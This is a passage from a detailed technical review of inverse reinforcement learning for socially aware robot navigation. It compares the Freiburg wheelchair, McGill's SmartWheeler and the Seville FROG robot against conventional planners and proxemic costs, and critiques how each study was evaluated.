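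The number of classes grows exponentially with the number of people. Four people form six pairs, which gives up to 64 combinations of passing left or right even without obstacles, so the program considers only a small part of them. It first handles obstacles by drawing the map's Voronoi diagram, the lines equally far from the two nearest obstacles. It turns this diagram into a small graph in which every loop-free route belongs to a different class, and keeps a few of the shortest routes for each person. Then it looks for pairs who would come close to each other and adds a version in which they pass on the other side. In one of Kuderer's tests, on a map of a million cells, the first step found all 249 loop-free routes in 0.7 seconds.

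### Sampling instead of single best paths

To learn the weights, the program has to compare the features of the recorded encounters with the averages E[f] that the model would produce. The 2012 version approximated these averages by using only the most likely trajectory in each class.

People wobble, hesitate and turn late, so their feature values are usually worse than those of the ideal trajectory. Suppose the best trajectory in class A has an acceleration value of 2 and the best in class B, an odd detour, has 10. Everyone in the recordings takes A, but their average value is 4. A model that contains only the two ideal trajectories can reach that average only by predicting that a quarter of people take B (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4). It then matches the feature exactly but predicts a detour that nobody made. Kretzschmar and colleagues found this fault in the earlier method, which favoured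 trajectories from highly unlikely classes.

The later model includes the ordinary variation within each class, and estimates E[f] from random samples. Sampling is difficult here because good encounters are rare among all the possible ones. A random change to 68 numbers nearly always produces something jerky, or a near-collision. Kretzschmar and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which takes the slope of the cost into account. One can picture the cost as the height of a landscape and the current trajectory as a ball lying in it. The program gives the ball a random push u, works out where it would roll over a number of small steps, and proposes the place where it ends up as the next sample. With

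H = θ·f(x) + ½‖u‖²

it accepts the proposal with probability min(1, exp(H_old − H_new)). H is the ball's height plus its energy of motion. An exact calculation of the rolling would leave H unchanged and the program would accept every proposal, so the rule only corrects for the error that the finite steps introduce.

Near-collisions are high ridges in this landscape, so the ball would almost never cross from one class to another. The program therefore starts a separate run of samples from the best trajectory in each class. It first learns the weights of the five continuous features by comparing each recording only with samples from the same class. It then learns the weights that govern the choice of class.

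Sampling is too slow for a moving robot, so the program on the wheelchair instead finds the best composite trajectory in each class it is considering. It then selects the one from the most likely class and drives the robot's part of it. The program plans 10 seconds ahead and leaves anything beyond that to an ordinary route planner. It recalculates five times a second, starting from the previous solution to save time.

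### Tests on recorded pedestrians

The group recorded four people for an hour with motion capture in an area of about 11 by 8 metres. To keep their minds off walking, the participants had to read and memorise numbered newspaper articles placed around the area. At a signal, all four walked to their next article, so they kept getting in each other's way. The recordings produced 81 composite trajectories. The second dataset consisted of the 71 encounters at the ETH hotel entrance.

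Kretzschmar and colleagues split each collection into five parts and predicted each part after training on the other four. They compared their model with its 2012 version, the social force model and reciprocal velocity obstacles, a method in which each agent picks a velocity that avoids a collision if the others do their share of the avoiding. They fitted the last two to the same features, and published settings for them did no better. The new model had the smallest displacement error on both collections for forecasts of up to four seconds.

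The comparison was careful, but its motion-capture half used the same four people in the training and test encounters. Good predictions there show that the model can handle new encounters between these four people, but they are weaker evidence that it can predict how others walk. The hotel recordings are better evidence of that.

Another experiment tested whether the predictions looked human. Ten people each watched 40 animated encounters, drawn equally from the recordings and three models, and judged whether each came from humans or a machine.

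| Source of the animation | Judged to be human |
|---|---|
| Recorded people | 79% |
| 2016 model | 68% |
| 2012 version | 40% |
| Social force model | 35% |

The new model did significantly better than the two older ones. Kretzschmar and colleagues don't report a test of the gap between it and the real recordings. With about 100 judgements for each source, 11 points could still be chance, but so small a test could also miss a real difference. (Kuderer's thesis gives the same percentages but describes recordings of three people, where the paper has four.)

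The 2012 version had most of the same features but scored only five points above the social force model, so the better sampling probably accounts for much of the improvement. People watching an animation can easily spot a forecast that sends someone the wrong way around a stranger, whatever its average acceleration. It is less clear how far the result applies to the wheelchair. The paper illustrates the model's predictions with random samples, which reproduce the variety of human paths, but the wheelchair always drives the most likely trajectory. If the judges also saw samples, they were judging movement somewhat different from the robot's.

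### Against a conventional planner

To test navigation, the group recorded two pedestrians evading a third person in a hallway. In ten scenarios, they kept the two pedestrians' recorded movements fixed and let a program control the third person. They compared the learned model with an A* planner that searched for a path through space and time, assuming each pedestrian would continue at constant velocity. They ran the planner with two settings for the minimum distance it had to keep from the pedestrians.

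| Program | Closest approach | Average speed | Time steps blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 0.34 m | 0.56 m/s | 0% |
| A*, 0.2 m setting | 0.16 m | 0.49 m/s | 1% |
| A*, 0.8 m setting | 0.38 m | 0.27 m/s | 60% |

The cautious planner kept 4 cm more distance than the learned model and spent most of its time standing still, an example of the freezing robot problem. The bold planner kept moving but came within 16 cm of people. Kretzschmar and colleagues conclude that their model navigates efficiently because it predicts that people will cooperate.

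But the pedestrians in this test were recordings of people who had already made room for somebody, and they would have moved the same way whatever program was being tested. The model's central assumption, that people cooperate, was therefore true before the test began, while the constant-velocity assumption was wrong whenever the pedestrians swerved. The test shows that a planner needs to foresee such swerves, but not that people would swerve for a robot. Kuderer acknowledges this limit in the thesis, counting only experiments with a real robot as a test of the interaction.

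The thesis also includes a version of the comparison that is more favorable to A*. The recorded pedestrians in this version had evaded the wheelchair while a person steered it, and the smallest gap was 0.3 m. Kuderer took this as the safety distance and varied the A* setting step by step. At the first setting where A* kept 0.3 m in every run, it stood still about 15% of the time. The learned model still did better, since it again kept the distance and never stopped, but the 60% figure depends heavily on the choice of a very cautious setting.

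A gap of 0.34 m is inside Hall's intimate zone, but the person steering the wheelchair also came that close.

### The wheelchair in the corridor

The real robot was an electric wheelchair with two laser scanners at the front and a desktop computer on the back. In each trial, two pedestrians walked towards it side by side, blocking the hallway. A planner that treats pedestrians as obstacles would find no way through. The learned model predicted that the two would move apart, and the wheelchair began to turn aside early.

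Kuderer ran ten trials with the learned model and ten with the A* planner. With A*, the wheelchair drove straight at the pedestrians, began to evade them only when it reached the safety distance, and stood still for an average of 2 seconds per run. It never had to stop when the learned model or a person steered it. The wheelchair also accelerated less with the learned model than with A*, which Kuderer takes as an indicator of comfort. Acceleration is probably a better indicator of comfort for somebody sitting in the wheelchair than for somebody walking towards it.

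In other runs, the wheelchair met an oncoming pedestrian in a corridor with an obstacle that wasn't on its map. The wheelchair had already chosen a side on which to pass the obstacle, and the model predicted that the pedestrian would take the other. In one run the pedestrian did. In another, the pedestrian took the side the wheelchair had chosen. Within about a second the model had changed its prediction, and the wheelchair switched sides. A wrong prediction is therefore not necessarily dangerous, at least with one pedestrian and enough space to change course. A separate safety system also slowed the wheelchair whenever it came too close to a collision, whatever the model predicted.

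The robot doesn't have to move like a pedestrian. Kuderer drove the wheelchair by hand in two styles, slowly at about 1 m from obstacles and faster at about 2 m, and IRL found weights that reproduced each style. In a new place with a narrow passage, the wheelchair drove through the middle with either set of weights, whereas a learned minimum distance of 2 m would have kept it out. These runs involved only obstacles, so they don't show whether a driver can teach the robot how to treat people.

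### When people don't cooperate as predicted

As Kuderer states, a single probability distribution over everybody's paths implies that all the walkers minimise one common cost and know what it is. The weights in that cost can differ from person to person. In an illustration in the thesis, raising one agent's weight on time from 1 to 10 makes all the others clear the way, because the model assumes they agree that this agent is in a hurry. A hospital robot with such weights would plan as if visitors knew that its delivery was urgent. The thesis and the 2016 paper both acknowledge that the assumption fails in an evacuation, where people look after themselves, but consider it reasonable in an office. Later models give each person a separate cost.

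There is some evidence that people treat robots differently from other pedestrians even when nobody is in a hurry. Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2016), in *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?*, had seven people walk through a gymnasium while a robot crossed their path at a steady 1.4 m/s. In 29% of 243 trials, a walker who was on course to cross first gave way to the robot instead, and the opposite never happened. Earlier research had found that when two pedestrians cross paths, the order of crossing is nearly always predictable 2.5 m before they meet. Vassallo and colleagues suggest that people gave way because they didn't know how the robot worked, weren't used to robots, or feared it would hurt their legs, since it looked heavy and metallic.

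With weights learned only from pedestrians, the model would wrongly predict that the walker goes first in such an encounter. It would slow the robot down, while the walker, wary of the robot, slows down too. Vassallo and colleagues also worry that a collaborative robot might cancel out people's own manoeuvres. Their robot never reacted to anybody, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen or how quickly the robot and the walker would resolve it. IRL could learn the difference from encounters that include a robot, as Kuderer proposes, but the motion-capture and hotel recordings include none. The same problem remains in *SHINE* (2024), which describes a planner that learns which class of path a person would choose but doesn't distinguish between robots and humans as moving obstacles.

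People in tight spaces may also not cooperate. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, had 80 people, two at a time, build towers of blocks while a robot crossed the same small workspace. The robot used five ways of predicting their movements in turn, including a planner that, like the Freiburg model, optimises the paths of people and robot together. Participants often didn't return the robot's cooperation, and the cooperative planner did no better than simpler baselines. Having a task to finish may have made them less obliging than visitors in a corridor. Some recent simulations allow for such behaviour. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026), for example, mixes pedestrians who adapt to the robot with others who ignore it.

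Stratton and colleagues also found that average displacement error did not reliably predict how well the robot navigated or what people thought of it. The cross-validation is therefore weaker evidence that people would find the robot pleasant, though it is still good evidence that the model of pedestrians is accurate.

The human-likeness test did ask people for their opinions, but not about comfort. Its ten judges watched animations, with no robot approaching them, and had to say whether a human had produced the movement. Human-like movement can still make others uncomfortable. People sometimes squeeze past strangers without looking up, and those in the motion-capture recordings were preoccupied with newspaper articles. Kuderer writes of a belief that people will find a robot with human-like behaviour more predictable and accept it better, but neither the thesis nor the 2016 paper reports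 asking the pedestrians in the hallway for their views.

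## The Montreal wheelchair: a cost learned from a human driver

A robot can learn how people on foot move among each other by observing pedestrians, or it can learn from a person who drives it. Kim and Pineau (2016), in *Socially Adaptive Path Planning in Human Environments Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a human driver to teach SmartWheeler, a motorised wheelchair at McGill University in Montreal that they hoped to use in a large shopping centre. They call a path socially adaptive if it resembles the one a human would plan in similar conditions. This definition does not include whether pedestrians are happy with the path.

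### A driver instead of a pedestrian

Because a person drives SmartWheeler in the demonstrations, every demonstration is a movement the wheelchair can make at its own size and speed. Demonstrations from pedestrians could include sidesteps, which the wheelchair can't make. The same camera supplies the features in training and in use, so they contain the same kinds of error in both.

The recordings also show people reacting to a wheelchair. *Learning Social Navigation from Demonstrations with Conditional Neural Processes* (2022) points out that datasets that record only pedestrians may miss any effect a robot has on the people near it. Kim and Pineau noticed one such effect in people walking towards the wheelchair, who often chose a side before it turned, so the robot learned to take the other side.

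The main disadvantage of learning from a human driver is that it is hard to collect much data. Kim and Pineau's training data came from one expert and consisted of 17 log files of one to three minutes each, so at most 51 minutes of driving. For *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation*, Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues (2023) mounted robot sensors on a helmet so that they didn't have to drive a robot around. Thirteen people wore it for about 20 hours and 100 km of walking. However, the helmet's sensors sat higher than most robots' and bobbed with every step. The researchers also had to work out the walkers' speeds from changes in position, while a robot can record its driver's commands.

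IRL can't separate good driving from personal habit when it learns from a single driver. When Kuderer drove the Freiburg wheelchair in two styles, IRL produced a different set of weights for each. This matters less if the driver owns the wheelchair. Kim and Pineau note that a disabled person who regularly uses a wheelchair produces plenty of joystick recordings, and this user may well want it to drive the way they do, though the people in the corridor might prefer somebody else's style.

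The expert could also see more than the camera. If the expert swerved to avoid someone outside the camera's view, the cost would be fitted as if something the camera recorded had caused the swerve. The wheelchair ran at a constant speed in both training and testing, so the expert could demonstrate where to steer but not how much to slow down near people.

### What the camera measures

The camera was a Kinect, a cheap sensor that records colour and depth. It has a 57-degree field of view and a range of about 5 m. SmartWheeler also has three laser scanners, but Kim and Pineau left them out of the learned system to test how well low-cost sensing would work.

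The program divides the floor in front of the wheelchair into a grid. From each cell, the wheelchair can move into the cell straight ahead or either of the two diagonally ahead. For each cell, the program measures the density, speed and direction of the people there and the distance to the goal, without tracking individual people.

Density is the number of points the depth camera records in the cell. To measure movement, the program matches pixels between two consecutive colour images, looks up each pixel's 3D position and subtracts the earlier position from the later one. It then corrects for the wheelchair's own motion and averages the velocities in each cell.

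The number of points is only a rough guide to the number of people. A person 2 m from the camera covers about four times as many pixels as the same person at 4 m, so one person nearby can produce a higher density than three people further away. Kim and Pineau describe no correction for this.

Each property has a high, a medium and a low level. Each level is a separate feature that equals 1 or 0, which makes twelve features. Henry and colleagues divided density and flow into ranges in a similar way. Kim and Pineau's main reason for doing so was noise, since a small measurement error changes nothing unless the value is close to a threshold. For direction, the levels stand for risk:

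- High risk means that something is moving into the cell from a neighbouring cell.
- Medium risk means that something is approaching from two cells away.
- Low risk means that whatever is in the cell is moving out.

If some people are entering a cell while others leave it, the cell counts as high risk.

### Fitting the weights

The cost of a move is the weighted sum of the features of the cell that the wheelchair enters. The model assumes that the driver usually makes cheap moves but sometimes makes more expensive ones. It gives action a in cell s the probability

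P(a | s) = exp(−Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(−Q(s, b))

where Q(s, a) is the cost of taking that action and then continuing as cheaply as possible, with later costs counting for less. The sum runs over all the actions available in the cell. This is called a softmax.

The likelihood of the recorded driving is the product of these probabilities over every move, and L(θ) is its logarithm. The calculation treats each demonstration as a separate problem in which the features of every cell stay fixed, even though people move while the wheelchair drives. It also assigns probabilities one action at a time, so it has the weakness at forks that Ziebart and colleagues described.

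To choose among the many sets of weights that fit the driving, Kim and Pineau use a method from Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A prior, P(θ), expresses how plausible each set of weights is before anyone looks at the data. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the weights given the driving is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the set of weights that makes this product largest, or equivalently maximises

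L(θ) + log P(θ)

An alternative is to average over all possible weights, but the average includes many that don't fit the demonstrations. Choi and Kim give an example with five places in a row and a large reward at the right-hand end. The demonstrator heads right from every place. Under the averaged reward, the best choice at the left-hand end is to stay there, while the MAP reward reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour. They also show that maximum entropy IRL is a MAP estimate with a uniform prior, which treats all weights as equally plausible.

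Kim and Pineau prefer weights of zero. If P(θ) is proportional to exp(−λ Σ|θᵢ|), the quantity to maximise becomes

L(θ) − λ Σ|θᵢ|

The second term, an L1 penalty, can remove a feature completely because it grows by λ per unit as soon as a weight moves away from zero. Suppose λ is 1. If increasing a weight from zero would improve L by 0.8 per unit, the penalty outweighs the improvement and the weight stays at exactly zero. If it would improve L by 1.5 per unit, the weight grows. A penalty on the squares of the weights grows very slowly near zero, so it would leave the feature in the first case with a small weight.

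(In the published formulas, the minus sign before Q is missing and the penalty has a plus sign. Taken literally, they would favour expensive moves and large weights, the opposite of what Kim and Pineau describe.)

### What the weights imply

Kim and Pineau give these as typical weights from their experiments:

| Property of the cell | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
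| Speed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Direction (risk) | 1.7 | 1.2 | −2.3 |
| Distance to goal | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

Suppose the wheelchair can enter either of two cells, both far from the goal. The first is crowded, but the people in it are leaving. The second is nearly empty, but someone is about to step into it. Their costs are

crowded, people leaving: 1.0 − 2.3 + 0.3 = −1.0

nearly empty, someone entering: −1.2 + 1.7 + 0.3 = 0.8

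The crowded cell's cost is 1.8 lower. If these were the only two choices and the rest of the journey had the same cost either way, under the model the driver would choose the crowded cell about 86% of the time. So when someone crosses its path, the wheelchair heads for where that person is now, because they will have moved on by the time it arrives.

All three of the wheelchair's moves take it one row forward, so every path to a given cell has the same number of steps, and adding a constant to the cost of every cell would change no decision. The negative costs therefore don't mean that the driver enjoyed entering those cells. The differences between the levels do affect decisions, and going from low to high adds 4.0 for direction, 2.2 for density and only 0.7 for distance to the goal.

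All three speed weights came out as zero, which surprised Kim and Pineau. They suggest that people in a crowd walk at very similar speeds, so the fitting procedure could learn little from speed. If so, the zeros don't show that speed is unimportant to drivers or pedestrians. A wheelchair with these weights would treat a child running into its path like an adult strolling into it, although the expert might have steered differently if a child had run past during the recordings.

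The definition of direction makes a whole steady stream of people count as high risk, because someone is always entering each cell as someone else leaves it. A crowded cell in the stream, far from the goal, then has a cost of 1.0 + 1.7 + 0.3 = 3.0, whether the people are walking the wheelchair's way or straight towards it. Kim and Pineau's wheelchair can follow a person with a gap behind them, but under these definitions a dense stream going its way is not favoured over an oncoming one. Henry and colleagues' features distinguish between these two cases.

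### From a cost to a moving wheelchair

The wheelchair uses the learned costs only part of the time. An ordinary planner finds the shortest route to the goal on a map. When a cell within about 4 m has high density, a local planner uses the learned costs to find the lowest-cost path to the point where that route leaves the camera's view. Separately, a collision detector with hand-written rules stops the wheelchair if an obstacle in front comes closer than about 1 m.

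In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Imitation Learning* (2013), Kim and Pineau had also trained a program to drive a robotic wheelchair by imitating a human pilot directly, turning camera measurements into driving commands without learning a cost. The wheelchair and a pedestrian had to swap places on a laboratory track 3 m wide. In the first demonstration, the pedestrian happened to walk straight, so the pilot turned right. The program then tended to turn right whatever the pedestrian did, until further training corrected it.

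A cost is less tied to particular situations than a set of commands for each one, because it contains preferences among features. The expert recorded the 17 logs mostly in an open laboratory full of people, and never drove in a hallway or through a door in them. Kim and Pineau used the same learned weights in every test, including one in a hallway.

### Three staged encounters

The comparison planner was the dynamic window approach, which Fox, Burgard and Thrun tested on the robot RHINO in *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (1996). At each moment, the planner searches only the combinations of forward and turning speed that the robot can reach within a short time and that still let it stop safely. It picks the combination that scores best on progress towards the goal, forward speed and distance to the next obstacle.

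Kim and Pineau staged three encounters and ran each one ten times with the IRL planner, ten times with the dynamic window planner and ten times with a human driver. In the first, a pedestrian and the wheelchair started 10 m apart and approached each other head-on. In the second, a pedestrian crossed from the right. In the third, several people approached from the front while another walked towards the goal on the wheelchair's left. The table gives averages for these encounters and for a later test in a busy hallway.

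| Situation | Closest distance: driver | IRL | Dynamic window | Time: driver | IRL | Dynamic window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 1.64 m | 1.62 m | 1.16 m | 10.5 s | 11.6 s | 11.0 s |
| Crossing | 1.49 m | 1.50 m | 0.75 m | 11.6 s | 11.6 s | 13.2 s |
| Several people | 1.00 m | 1.13 m | 0.86 m | 9.5 s | 8.6 s | 12.1 s |
| Busy hallway | 0.97 m | 1.06 m | 0.73 m | 41.3 s | 49.4 s | 45.3 s |

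The distances are from the centre of the wheelchair to the centre of the person. If half the wheelchair and half a person together measure about 0.55 m, the dynamic window planner left a gap of 20 cm in the crossing encounter, while IRL left nearly a metre.

The effect of the direction feature is also clearest in that encounter. The dynamic window planner steered away from the pedestrian's current position and into their path, then often had to stop and wait. The driver and the IRL planner both steered towards the pedestrian's current position and passed behind them.

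In the head-on encounter, IRL's closest distance was within 2 cm of the driver's, but the 95% confidence intervals were ±0.15 m and ±0.12 m, so the true difference could be about 20 cm. IRL's distance was still clearly nearer to the driver's than the dynamic window planner's was. Kim and Pineau don't say whether the test driver was also the expert who supplied the training data. If it was the same person, these results show only that the wheelchair learned that person's habits, not that it drives as people generally do.

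Kim and Pineau also measured how far away the pedestrian was when the wheelchair began to turn sharply. In the head-on encounter, this distance was 3.04 m for the driver, 3.21 m for IRL and 2.64 m for the dynamic window planner. The measure is not very informative in the third encounter, because the oncoming people started only 3 to 4 m away and all three averages fell in that range.

In the third encounter, the wheelchair reached the goal almost a second sooner with IRL than with the human driver. Both avoided the oncoming people by following the person who was walking towards the goal. Once the oncoming people had passed, the wheelchair using the learned cost went straight for the goal, while the driver kept following a little longer. The driver may have been reluctant to cut across behind somebody or have reacted more slowly, and the twelve features can't represent either.

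The dynamic window approach is a weak baseline here. Kim and Pineau acknowledge that the original version has succeeded mostly in static environments, and they reject the extensions for moving obstacles because these typically require every obstacle's exact velocity. Their planner also had information about people's movement that the baseline lacked. Like Henry and colleagues, they didn't test against sensible hand-set weights. The 1 m stopping rule may also have contributed to IRL's distances. They don't report how often it stopped the wheelchair or whether it was active with the other planner.

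### A busy hallway

In the last test, the wheelchair travelled the length of a university hallway and back during school hours, ten times with each method. A rider took over when they thought it necessary. The rider sent 18% of the driving commands with IRL and 68% with the dynamic window planner, which often got stuck in the crowd.

The runs with the dynamic window planner were therefore mostly human driving, which is why, according to Kim and Pineau, they were faster than the IRL runs. They still came closer to people than the runs a human drove from start to finish, perhaps because the occupant took over only after the wheelchair was stuck among pedestrians. Kim and Pineau don't say whether the occupant knew which planner was driving. If the occupant did know, expectations could have influenced the decision to take over, but they are unlikely to account for a gap of 50 percentage points.

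The wheelchair took 20% longer under IRL than with the human driver, even though a person sometimes intervened. It also began avoiding people earlier, at 1.32 m compared with 1.06 m. Most of the interventions were due to the camera, which couldn't detect anyone behind or beside the wheelchair. The camera also missed people hidden behind others, so the wheelchair would avoid the first person but not the second. Kim and Pineau conclude that the system could not yet run fully autonomously, and expect better tracking and more cameras to solve this.

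Because someone was sitting in SmartWheeler, passers-by could easily have taken it for an ordinary powered wheelchair. This makes the comparison between the planners fairer, but people might give an empty wheelchair a different amount of room. Nguyen and colleagues raise a similar doubt about demonstrations in which a human operator follows the robot, since it is unclear how this changes people's reactions. *Towards Real-World Applications with an Autonomous Powered Wheelchair* (2026) has the opposite limitation, as the early indoor demonstrations it describes had nobody on board. It argues that with a user in the seat, the system should support their driving instead of replacing it.

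### Comfort inferred from distance

Kim and Pineau write that the IRL planner's path in the head-on encounter likely made both the pedestrian and the person in the wheelchair feel more comfortable and safe. For the third encounter, they hypothesise that pedestrians would prefer the IRL planner's behaviour to the dynamic window planner's. They report no ratings from or interviews with either group. They infer comfort from distance, because people like to keep some space from strangers and expect a wheelchair to start avoiding them in good time.

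That is reasonable when the alternative is a gap of 20 cm. It is less certain in the crossing encounter, where distance was not the only difference. People in Neggers's experiments were more comfortable when a robot passed in front of them, but under the learned cost the wheelchair passes behind. Someone who sees a wheelchair turn towards them may not realise that it is heading for the space they are about to leave. We can't tell from the expert's recordings whether the extra distance makes up for this, because they show the driver's choices but not what the pedestrian thought of them.

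## The Seville robots: learned costs compared with Hall's distances

Kim and Pineau compared their learned cost with a planner that did not account for personal space. A harder test is to compare a learned cost with one that an engineer wrote to protect that space. Ramón-Vigo, Pérez-Higueras and colleagues at Pablo de Olavide University in Seville did this while working on FROG, a robot guide for the Lisbon zoo and the Royal Alcázar, a Seville palace that can have more than 5,000 visitors a day. In *Transferring human navigation behaviors into a robot local planner* (2014), they fitted one cost to recordings of pedestrians, based another on Hall's proxemics, and checked which came closer to the way people walk.

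### One neighbour at a time

The model describes each situation by three numbers about the nearest person:

- the distance d to that person
- the bearing θ, the direction in which the person lies
- the approach angle φ, the person's heading relative to the robot's

It leaves out the goal, the obstacles and everyone else. With distance in steps of half a metre and the angles in steps of 35 to 40 degrees, there are 11 × 6 × 8 = 528 situations. In each, the robot picks one of eight forward speeds (from 0.7 to 2.1 m/s) and one of 11 turning speeds.

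A weighted sum of these three numbers would make a poor reward, because half a metre would have to matter equally whether the person was in front or to one side. Ramón-Vigo and colleagues used Gaussian process IRL instead, a method that Levine and colleagues introduced in 2011. It stores rewards u for a selection of situations and estimates the reward everywhere else from these, relying most on the situations that are most similar. Another group of numbers, h, determines how much each feature counts towards similarity. The algorithm looks for the u and h that maximise

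P(u, h | D) ∝ P(u, h) · ∫ P(D | r) P(r | u, h) dr

where D is the demonstrations and r is a complete reward function. P(D | r) is the probability that maximum entropy IRL gives the demonstrations under that reward, P(r | u, h) is the probability of the reward given the stored values, and P(u, h) is a prior. The resulting reward can treat half a metre as too close in front of someone but acceptable beside them.

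The cost used for comparison puts two bell-shaped Gaussian functions around each person, following Kirby and colleagues. The front one has a spread of 1.2 m ahead and 0.8 m to the sides, and the back one has a spread of 0.6 m. The cost therefore falls to 61% of its peak at a distance of 1.2 m in front of a person, 0.8 m to the side or 0.6 m behind. Ramón-Vigo and colleagues worked out the best action in every situation under each cost, using the same model of how the robot and the person move.

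### A small and uneven advantage

The demonstrations came from two sites in the ETH recordings, the entrances to a hotel and a university building. A pedestrian counted as an expert if they walked at least 2 m and, for at least six time steps, had another person within a rectangle reaching 4 m ahead and 2 m to each side. This gave 103 episodes from 51 walkers at one site and 47 episodes from 28 walkers at the other.

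The researchers tested the policies on the remaining walkers. At each point on a track, they compared the walker's actual speed with the speed each policy would have chosen. The robot never carried out the policy's choice, so errors could not build up along the path. The table gives the average errors in forward speed, in m/s, with standard deviations.

| Learned policy trained at | Tested at | Learned | Proxemic |
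|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Hotel | 0.267 ± 0.184 | 0.363 ± 0.217 |
| University | University | 0.329 ± 0.214 | 0.371 ± 0.231 |
| Hotel | University | 0.300 ± 0.198 | 0.367 ± 0.216 |
| University | Hotel | 0.255 ± 0.187 | 0.279 ± 0.157 |
| Both | Hotel | 0.280 ± 0.195 | 0.361 ± 0.216 |
| Both | University | 0.258 ± 0.160 | 0.269 ± 0.177 |

The learned policy was slightly closer in every row. The largest gap, 0.096 m/s, is about half the 0.2 m/s step between available speeds. Pérez-Higueras's doctoral thesis, *Social navigation of autonomous robots in populated environments* (2018), gives the same averages with standard errors. Judging by these errors, the gap is clearly larger than chance only in the first and fifth rows, both tested at the hotel. The learned policy was also closer in turning speed throughout, by 0.016 rad/s in the first test, or about one degree per second.

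The proxemic policy's error at the university is 0.371 in one row and 0.269 in another. The two figures should be about the same whatever the other policy was trained on, because the proxemic policy learned nothing from the recordings. The difference is larger than any gap between the two policies, and neither the paper nor the thesis explains it.

The comparison also favours the learned reward, because the algorithm adjusted it to pedestrians at these sites while the proxemic cost kept its original widths. It would have been fairer to fit those widths to the same pedestrians, as Kretzschmar and colleagues did with the parameters of the social force model. The test therefore supports fitting a cost to data, but it doesn't show that Hall's zones are the wrong shape for that cost.

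Both policies had large errors, partly because neither knew where the walker was going. Ramón-Vigo and colleagues thought that considering only the nearest person also contributed, so they tried choosing the action with the highest total value over everybody nearby. The learned policy's average error over the six tests then rose from 0.282 to 0.305 m/s, perhaps because the reward for the nearest person already reflects some of the effect of the others, who were there when the walkers made their choices. Adding their values would count that effect twice.

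In the thesis, Pérez-Higueras added a second reward based on the density of people ahead, to the left and to the right. The average error in forward speed fell to 0.239 m/s, but the error in turning speed hardly changed. Pérez-Higueras describes the overall improvement over proxemics as slight.

### Half a metre apart

In the recordings, the nearest person was sometimes only 0.5 m away, well inside Hall's personal zone. This seems to fit the earlier objection, which Ramón-Vigo and colleagues also cite, that Hall's zones describe people who are interacting. The half-metre gaps have at least three possible explanations.

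The two people may have been strangers who were comfortable that close, strangers who put up with it because there was no room, or companions. When the nearest person was less than a metre away, they were typically at the walker's side, and in most of the data the two were heading the same way. The 2014 paper interprets this as people following the local flow, while the thesis interprets it as people walking in a group. If they were friends, half a metre is roughly the distance Hall would have predicted.

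Lack of room is also a plausible explanation, at least at the university, where people converged on a narrow entrance. According to the thesis, only 17% of the frames there contain anyone, but about a third of those contain seven or more people. Showing that strangers are comfortable at half a metre would require cases in which they came that close despite having plenty of free space, and preferably their own opinion of the distance. Neither the paper nor the thesis separates such cases from the rest.

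IRL learns a reward that favours whatever the experts did, so if many of them were walking with a companion, the reward will favour staying at someone's side and matching their pace. This could account for part of the learned policy's advantage in forward speed, since the proxemic cost penalises closeness to every neighbour. But a tour-guide robot using that reward might also fall into step half a metre from strangers who aren't on its tour.

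Luber, Spinello and colleagues (2012), in *Socially-aware robot navigation*, had made a similar comparison with a different method. They grouped recordings of pairs of pedestrians into motion prototypes, which are typical patterns of how two people move relative to each other. The robot's planner turned these into costs that changed as people moved. This comparison also measured only resemblance to human motion, and the prototypes reproduced people's relative motion better than a proxemic baseline did. Since a prototype describes a whole encounter, it can represent a walker who starts to turn aside early, which a fixed zone around each person can't.

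### From pedestrians to a guide robot

The policy would have suited FROG badly, since the policy's slowest speed was 0.7 m/s and the robot's software limited it to 0.8 m/s. The group therefore added the learned reward, as a cost, to the three existing terms in the dynamic window planner: progress to the goal, distance to obstacles and closeness to the planned route. They set the weights of all four terms by hand, so IRL determined which positions near a person were worse than others, but not how much that mattered compared with progress to the goal.

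Pérez-Higueras reports controlled outdoor tests with a smaller robot, with nominally four runs for each cost. In one setting, three people stood talking. In the other, people walked towards the robot, across its path and past it.

| Cost | Standing: time | Standing: closest distance | Walking: time | Walking: closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No social cost | 50.7 s | 0.82 m | 59.2 s | 0.20 m |
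| Proxemic | 71.0 s | 1.05 m | 68.4 s | 0.38 m |
| Learned, nearest person | 54.3 s | 1.29 m | 69.5 s | 0.20 m |
| Learned, everyone nearby | 58.9 s | 1.69 m | 61.2 s | 0.60 m |
| Learned, nearest person and density | 53.3 s | 1.01 m | 60.2 s | 0.33 m |

Among standing people, the robot kept more distance and took less time with the learned cost for the nearest person than with the proxemic cost. Among walking people, it came as close with that learned cost as it did with no social cost. Pérez-Higueras prefers the last version, which was quick in both settings but brought the robot slightly closer to people than the proxemic cost did. The thesis suggests that inefficient programming may have slowed the proxemic runs.

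The cost function that summed over everyone nearby produced the greatest distance from people in both settings, although it had been worse at imitating pedestrians. A researcher would therefore choose a different cost function depending on whether they measured resemblance to pedestrians or distance from them.

At the Royal Alcázar, researchers from the University of Twente observed and interviewed visitors who followed FROG's tours in June 2014. The visitors felt safe and were impressed, but they found the 80 kg robot jerky and a little slow, and often didn't know where it was about to go or whether they were in its way. Pérez-Higueras concludes that visitors seemed to accept the navigation, reasoning that the learned cost was never meant to show the robot's intentions. The interviews don't show whether the learned cost was better than Hall's distances, because FROG did not give comparable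 tours with a proxemic cost. The people interviewed had also been following the robot, while the cost was meant for people in its way. According to the thesis, the learned cost made the robot behave correctly only in some particular situations.

### Learning costs for a path planner

The Seville group next worked on TERESA, a telepresence robot meant to let elderly people take part in events at a day centre when they couldn't travel there. They replaced their division of the world into a few hundred situations with RRT*, a planner that works in continuous space. RRT* picks random points on the floor and connects each one to a growing tree of paths by the lowest-cost branch available. It then reconnects any nearby branches that would have a lower cost if they went through the new point. The longer it runs, the closer its path comes to the lowest-cost one.

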